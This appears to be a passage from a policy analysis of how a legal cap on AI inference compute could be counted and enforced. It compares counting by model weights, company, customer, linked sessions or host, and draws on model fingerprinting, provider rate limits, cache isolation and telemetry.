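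Results of behavioural tests also depend heavily on the conditions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an older method run by Zhang and colleagues scored 0.988 when every model received plain prompts, but 0.556 when many of the models received prompts in a chat format. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports detection rates of 81% to 98% for another method after models were further trained or compressed, but that method scored 0.516 in the *Stemma* comparison.

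Models can also behave similarly without sharing weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words to which models gave the highest probability after 250 fixed prompts. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, while models fine-tuned from a known base scored 0.39 against that base. For DeepSeek's five distilled models, the true base was always among the two closest candidates but ranked first only once. Compressed copies were closer to their originals. An 8-bit copy scored 0.92, and 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85, only slightly above the 0.81 for the closest pair of different models, a Qwen base model and its chat version.

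A developer can also plant a fingerprint, a response that identifies the model, before releasing it. With the method in *FPEdit* (2025), the planted response survived compression almost perfectly. In merged models, it appeared at least 99% of the time when the marked model supplied 80% or more of the mixture, but only 58% of the time at 70%. A fingerprint planted now won't be in copies that people have already downloaded.

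The remaining option is to require a record of which models each model was built from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials" and a standard for documenting where models come from. A record could list merges and distillation that tests may miss, but only if developers fill it in honestly. Wu and colleagues note that published descriptions of models may leave out the base model.

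| Evidence | What it can establish | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Two files are identical | Any change to the file, however small |
| Comparison of weights | Two models share trained weights | No access to the weights; shuffled units, for some tests |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Two models are probably related | Altered answers, different prompt formats, shared training data |
| Recorded lineage | The declared history, including merges and distillation | Missing or false entries |

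### Too narrow or too broad

The rule would fail even with better tests, because neither definition of "same weights" gives a useful total. If the law treated only exact copies as the same weights, a firm could run Team's ten thousand agents on ten thousand files that differed by one digit each, and each file would count as a separate system.

A lineage rule would prevent that trick by counting descendants together, but it would also group unrelated firms. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. If each derivative ran on the equivalent of one H100 at full speed, the family would reach the cap. Qwen is many separately trained models, so a strict rule would divide it into smaller families, but a popular family could still include thousands of firms. The rule would also count Composer's users together with everyone else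 running Moonshot's model, even if they had never heard of Moonshot.

### Counting by operator, data centre or host

A cap can avoid this problem by adding up all the computation each operator uses to run models. It would count Airbnb's customised models together because Airbnb runs them, and DoorDash's 25 families together for the same reason. The hospital would answer only for its own servers. Nobody would need to establish where a model came from, and changing the weights would not help anyone evade the cap. But the regulator would have to trust operators with their own hardware to report honestly unless it could inspect that hardware.

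Counting AI systems by data centre makes inspection easier, and a size threshold would leave out offices and homes. But one data centre can run many firms' work, so this method is better for finding operators than for defining systems. A rule could require any site able to perform 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, to register and name whoever controls the chips.

A hosting company could instead be responsible for its customers' totals. This suits firms that rent, since the host has billing records and can suspend an account. Some hosts serve the model themselves and can count tokens. Others rent out bare chips and may see only how many chips a customer has and how much power those chips draw. These hosts could report capacity, which would overstate the use of any customer whose chips were often idle. Ansari cites an argument that capable open-weight models make control through a few large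 cloud companies partly obsolete, because people can run the models in many other places.

These approaches work best together. Operators would be legally responsible for their totals, hosts would report large customers, and registering large sites would reveal operators that own their chips. If a host and an operator reported the same work, the regulator would count it once, under the operator's name.

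### What stays uncounted on private hardware

This arrangement would still miss home computers, office servers and small data centres, but that gap is tolerable for a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. A home computer that writes 50 tokens a second with a model of 10 billion active parameters uses 10^12 FLOP/s, so reaching the cap would take 100 million of them. A firm with 50 H100s could reach at most 0.05% of the cap. Many small operators could pool their machines, since cooperating agents need little bandwidth, but anyone building a pool large enough to matter would have to recruit or hijack an enormous number of machines.

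Small private use can still be dangerous. The House chairs write that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Someone could use such a model on a few rented chips, and a FLOP/s cap near Aguirre's level would not affect them.

Large private clusters are the more serious gap for a cap. Their owners once had to train or steal a strong model to run one at scale, but now they can download one. The cap is equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which at 700 watts each would draw up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone. A private company would find that hard to hide from its electricity and chip suppliers, but a government might be able to. According to IANS, the House committees found a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers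 to run on a network cut off from the internet. The size of that network is not public, and it could not be learned from hosts, developers or download counts.

The case for ignoring small operators depends on the cap staying high. A cap low enough to restrict a team of a thousand agents would apply to clusters of roughly 70 H100s running at 30% of full speed. A government would then have to find every private cluster of that size, and many ordinary companies could own one.

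## What each counting rule would do to commercial AI services

If regulators leave small operators alone, a cap's commercial effects fall mainly on large providers and depend heavily on the counting rule. For example, an imaginary provider runs one model at 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for 500 million users, close to the high estimate for Google in May 2026. The model has 100 billion active parameters. Consumer chats take 70% of the computation, business customers 28% and the provider's own research 2%.

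| What the law counts together | What the provider must change | What it would be tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on one set of weights | Cut the model's use by 60% | Release several nearly identical models |
| Everything the company runs | Cut its total use by 60% | Split into separate firms or license the model to other hosts |
| Each customer's sessions | Link related accounts and report the largest | Help big customers divide their accounts |
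| Sessions that pass content to one another | Restrict memory shared between customers and test isolation | Leave the links in systems it doesn't run |

### Counting by weights or by company

Under a weights rule, the provider could comply by spreading its users over three slightly different versions of its model. The versions couldn't share batches or cached text, but in a fleet this large, that would waste only a small share of the computation.

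If the regulator treated the three versions as one model, the provider could send 60% of its tokens to a smaller model with 20 billion active parameters. The large model would then run at exactly 10^20 FLOP/s and the small one at 3 × 10^19. Everyone would keep access, but many users would get worse answers.

A company rule adds the two models together, so the provider would have to send 75% of its tokens to the small one. If it kept only the large model, it would have to choose whom to turn away. Its business customers and its own research together use 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so protecting both would leave consumers with 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a seventh of what they use now.

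It could also raise prices until demand fell by 60%. If a 1% price rise always reduces use by *e*%, the necessary increase is:

new price / old price = 2.5^(1/e)

The price would rise 2.5 times if *e* is 1, and about 1.6 times if *e* is 2. Providers already charge more for more computation. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference.

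Competition would limit the increase, because many customers could move to rivals with room under their own caps. Fifteen smaller companies with 10^19 FLOP/s to spare could take on all the displaced work. The world would then run as much AI as before, and the cap would mainly have limited one company's market share.

That would help small providers, but it would also make expensive models harder to pay for. Ord compares the traditional business of selling language models to selling software, which has high development costs and a low cost for each extra customer. If our provider's users fell from 500 million to 200 million, each would have to cover 2.5 times as much of the cost of training. Someone who wants to slow frontier training might welcome this, but a training limit would do that more directly.

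The provider could avoid the cut by splitting into three firms, although a common-control test would count them as one if the owners stayed the same. If the provider instead licensed the model to independent hosts, they would be harder to count as one, since each would control its own chips and customers.

### The limits providers already set

Commercial rate limits are the closest existing practice to a cap. To set them, providers have had to decide whose use to add together, and they have made different choices.

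Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, each organisation has a separate limit for each model or group of models. One combined limit covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8, for example, but Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each have their own. An organisation on the highest standard tier could process 84 million input tokens a minute by using all nine listed groups at once, compared with the 10 million allowed for most single models. A weights rule has the same weakness, because an organisation gets another allowance with each model it adds.

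OpenAI sets limits for organisations and the projects within them, not for individual users, and some of its models share a limit. Under its services agreement of May 2025, a customer's affiliates can use the customer's organisation ID, or sign their own orders and get separate IDs. This makes sense for billing, but under a cap it would let a corporate group get a second allowance by having an affiliate sign its own order.

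Google applies its Gemini API limits to each project, however many keys the project has. A reply in the forum thread *Are the Gemini API limits per project/account or per key?* recommends separate projects for uses that need different limits. But Google Cloud's terms forbid customers from using its services in a way intended to get around quotas. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, each tier's monthly spending cap covers the entire billing account, so Google combines linked projects when capping spending but not when limiting tokens.

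The sales channel can change the unit too. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* describes a version of Anthropic's platform sold through Amazon, with starting limits that apply to each workspace. Anthropic manages those limits itself, so it could probably combine a customer's use there with that customer's use of Anthropic's own service.

Providers set usage limits to share out capacity, prevent abuse and control bills. They raise these limits for customers who ask and pay, which a regulator couldn't allow under a legal cap. They also set the limits in tokens, requests or dollars instead of FLOP, and the limits don't cover the provider's own research.

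Two of the methods would still be useful. Anthropic uses a "token bucket", in which a customer's allowance refills continuously up to a maximum. Applied to a cap, the most a system could compute in a period would be:

maximum FLOP = bucket size + refill rate × seconds

With a refill rate of 10^20 FLOP/s and a bucket holding one minute's allowance, a system could perform at most 3.66 × 10^23 FLOP in an hour, 1.7% more than at a steady 10^20 FLOP/s. The rule would allow a brief spike when someone pastes in a long document, without letting a project exceed the cap for long.

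OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic can grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer that has reached a million input tokens a minute should increase its use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer using our provider's model would need about three and a half hours to reach Aguirre's reporting level of 10^18 FLOP/s, and a little over six to reach the cap. If the law set a similar limit, a regulator could get a few hours' warning of a very large project.

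### Counting by customer

A customer rule would not affect our provider's ordinary chats and would barely change prices. All its business customers together use 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so none of them can exceed the cap, and at most 70 can reach the reporting level. The provider would also have to report its research, which uses 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The work would be mostly administrative. The provider would convert tokens into FLOP, add up each customer's use of all its models, and link affiliates that have separate IDs. It would have little commercial reason to search thoroughly for affiliates, because a customer near the cap would also be one of its best customers. The law would therefore need to penalize providers that helped customers divide their accounts.

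Resellers are the difficult case because one account may serve thousands of people or millions. If each end user averages 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, as our provider's consumers do, a reseller with 5,000 users needs less than 0.002% of the cap. It would reach the reporting level with about 2.9 million users and the cap with about 286 million. A regulator can safely ignore most resellers, but a very successful app could be mistaken for an illegal AI system.

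OpenAI's agreement bans reselling access to an account but lets customers build applications for their own end users. Under a cap, an app with three million users raises the same counting question as a reseller, so the contracts don't remove the problem.

The simplest solution would be for the reseller to report any end user whose usage exceeds a set rate and show that the rest are separate people or firms. OpenAI already advises developers to set a usage limit for each user and to impose a hard cap or a manual review on anyone who exceeds it. Resellers might reasonably refuse to give their customer lists to a supplier that could poach the customers, so the reports should go to the regulator. An inspector would also have to check some of the reports, because a firm could hide a large team by setting up a reseller and inventing its users.

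Small providers would find reporting harder to afford than large ones. Keep the Future Human equates the reporting level with about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth roughly $5 million. That is a modest amount of hardware for an AI company, and the same money will buy more computation each year. A regulator could accept one annual total from a provider running far below the cap, and ask for customer-level reports only from larger providers or when a customer seems to be splitting its work.

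### Counting linked sessions

If the law counted sessions together unless the provider showed they were isolated, our provider would start at 2.5 times the cap. To show isolation, it would have to stop any memory store from carrying one customer's text to another within a day, keep customers' cached text apart, and test the result. Memory within a single account could stay, because no account is large enough for it to matter.

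The more text customers have in common, the more delay and computation separate caches would add. *Governing the KV Cache* measured the delay before the first token of a reply from a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 chip. When the server had already cached the first 2,119 tokens of the prompt, the delay was 32.8 milliseconds, compared with 149.6 milliseconds without the cache. A customer who could no longer use text cached for someone else would wait about a tenth of a second longer, and the server would have to process that text again.

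*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) tested SafeKV, a system that keeps private text separate and lets customers share the rest. On the same hardware, SafeKV's throughput was up to 2.66 times that of two existing isolation methods.

Our provider would probably lose much less than that, because most of what its consumers share is its own system prompt. If each user starts five chats a day and the prompt is 2,000 tokens long, reading it afresh for every chat would take 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 5% of the provider's computation. With a 20,000-token prompt, the figure would be 46%. This extra computation would count towards the cap, so a badly written isolation rule could push a provider further over it.

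Providers could avoid most of this. A server finds cached text using a code for each block of tokens, and each block's code depends on the one before. Mixing a customer's secret value into the first code therefore separates all of that customer's cached text from other customers'. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes adding the value only where customers' prompts begin to differ, so that they can still share the common opening. The paper estimates that this would preserve 93% of the time saved by caching if 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens were shared, and 63% if 1,500 were. These figures are calculations, not measurements of a working system. The approach suits a cap well because sharing a system prompt that the provider wrote passes no information from one customer to another.

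Confidential computing would add its own overhead, which depends on the hardware and the workload. Our provider needs the equivalent of 250,000 H100s at full speed, so it would need about 2,500 more for every 1% of throughput lost. Requiring confidential computing for every chat would be wasteful, because only a few customers could be running anything near the cap.

The provider would also be tempted to hide links. For example, it could drop its own shared memory product and recommend a partner's database, whose records it wouldn't hold.

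### Counting the amount or the use

The rules that interfere least with ordinary users require the regulator to know the most. Under a weights or company rule, the regulator needs only totals. Under a customer rule, it needs names and rates, and under a linked-sessions rule, it needs some record of who passed what to whom.

Caputo warns that, while rules on training can focus on a few companies and avoid intruding on users, a government with the power to monitor in detail how people use AI could abuse it, especially once AI becomes an essential part of their lives. Counting computation is more familiar. According to Caputo, the American executive order that President Trump revoked had a trigger for data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s, the same number as Aguirre's cap. A regulator can apply such a test without learning what anyone is computing.

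Aguirre replies that oversight could be limited to telemetry (automatic readings from the hardware), with no direct access to data or models. The monitoring software could be open to inspection, so anyone could check that it recorded nothing else. Aguirre still expects objections about privacy, and acknowledges that the plan looks somewhat like nationalising computation, since the government would have a lot of control over how people used it.

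Telemetry works well for a cap on fleets, but a customer rule also needs aggregate reports on large customers. Our provider would send at most 70 such reports for its business customers. The regulator would need to ask about a customer's use only if that customer's total across all providers passed 10^20 FLOP/s, or if several customers appeared to be working together.

### Whether a cap should restrict mass services

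Some people might want a cap to restrict our provider's 500 million users because they see scale itself as a risk. Ord calls the number of copies a company can run a "key parameter for AI governance" because it affects how much a new model changes the world on the day it is ready. He also describes a feedback loop in which cheap human-level AI earns large profits, which pay for more copies. A company cap would limit the number of copies multiplied by the computation each one uses, so a company could run many modest copies or fewer powerful ones.

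A large fleet can also change its purpose quickly. The chips used to answer recipe questions in the afternoon could all be running AI research by the evening, with the same weights already loaded. A customer rule would forbid this, but the regulator might depend on the provider's own reports to detect it. A company that could never use more than 10^20 FLOP/s would have little reason to own so many chips.

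A company cap could increase the activity it is supposed to slow. Our provider could comply by closing its chatbot and giving the full 10^20 FLOP/s to its own research, twenty times as much as before. That would bring it much closer to the runaway that Aguirre fears.

FLOP/s is also a poor measure of a chatbot's influence. If the provider moved everyone to the smaller model, its computation would fall by 80%, but 500 million people would still depend on one company's answers. A rule based on the number of users or on market share would address this dependence more directly. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* calls compute limits a "somewhat blunt tool" that, unless set quite low, probably wouldn't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. It relies on liability and safety regulation for those risks.

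The best reason to limit whole fleets is that a provider could suddenly switch from chats to research, but a regulator could address this without limiting chats by restricting how fast the provider's own research computation grows, much as OpenAI restricts sudden growth in a customer's traffic. If our provider could expand its research computation by no more than 10% a week, going from 5 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 31 weeks. Inspectors would still have to check that the provider wasn't recording research as customers' work, which they could do by comparing its largest accounts with the payments it received for them.
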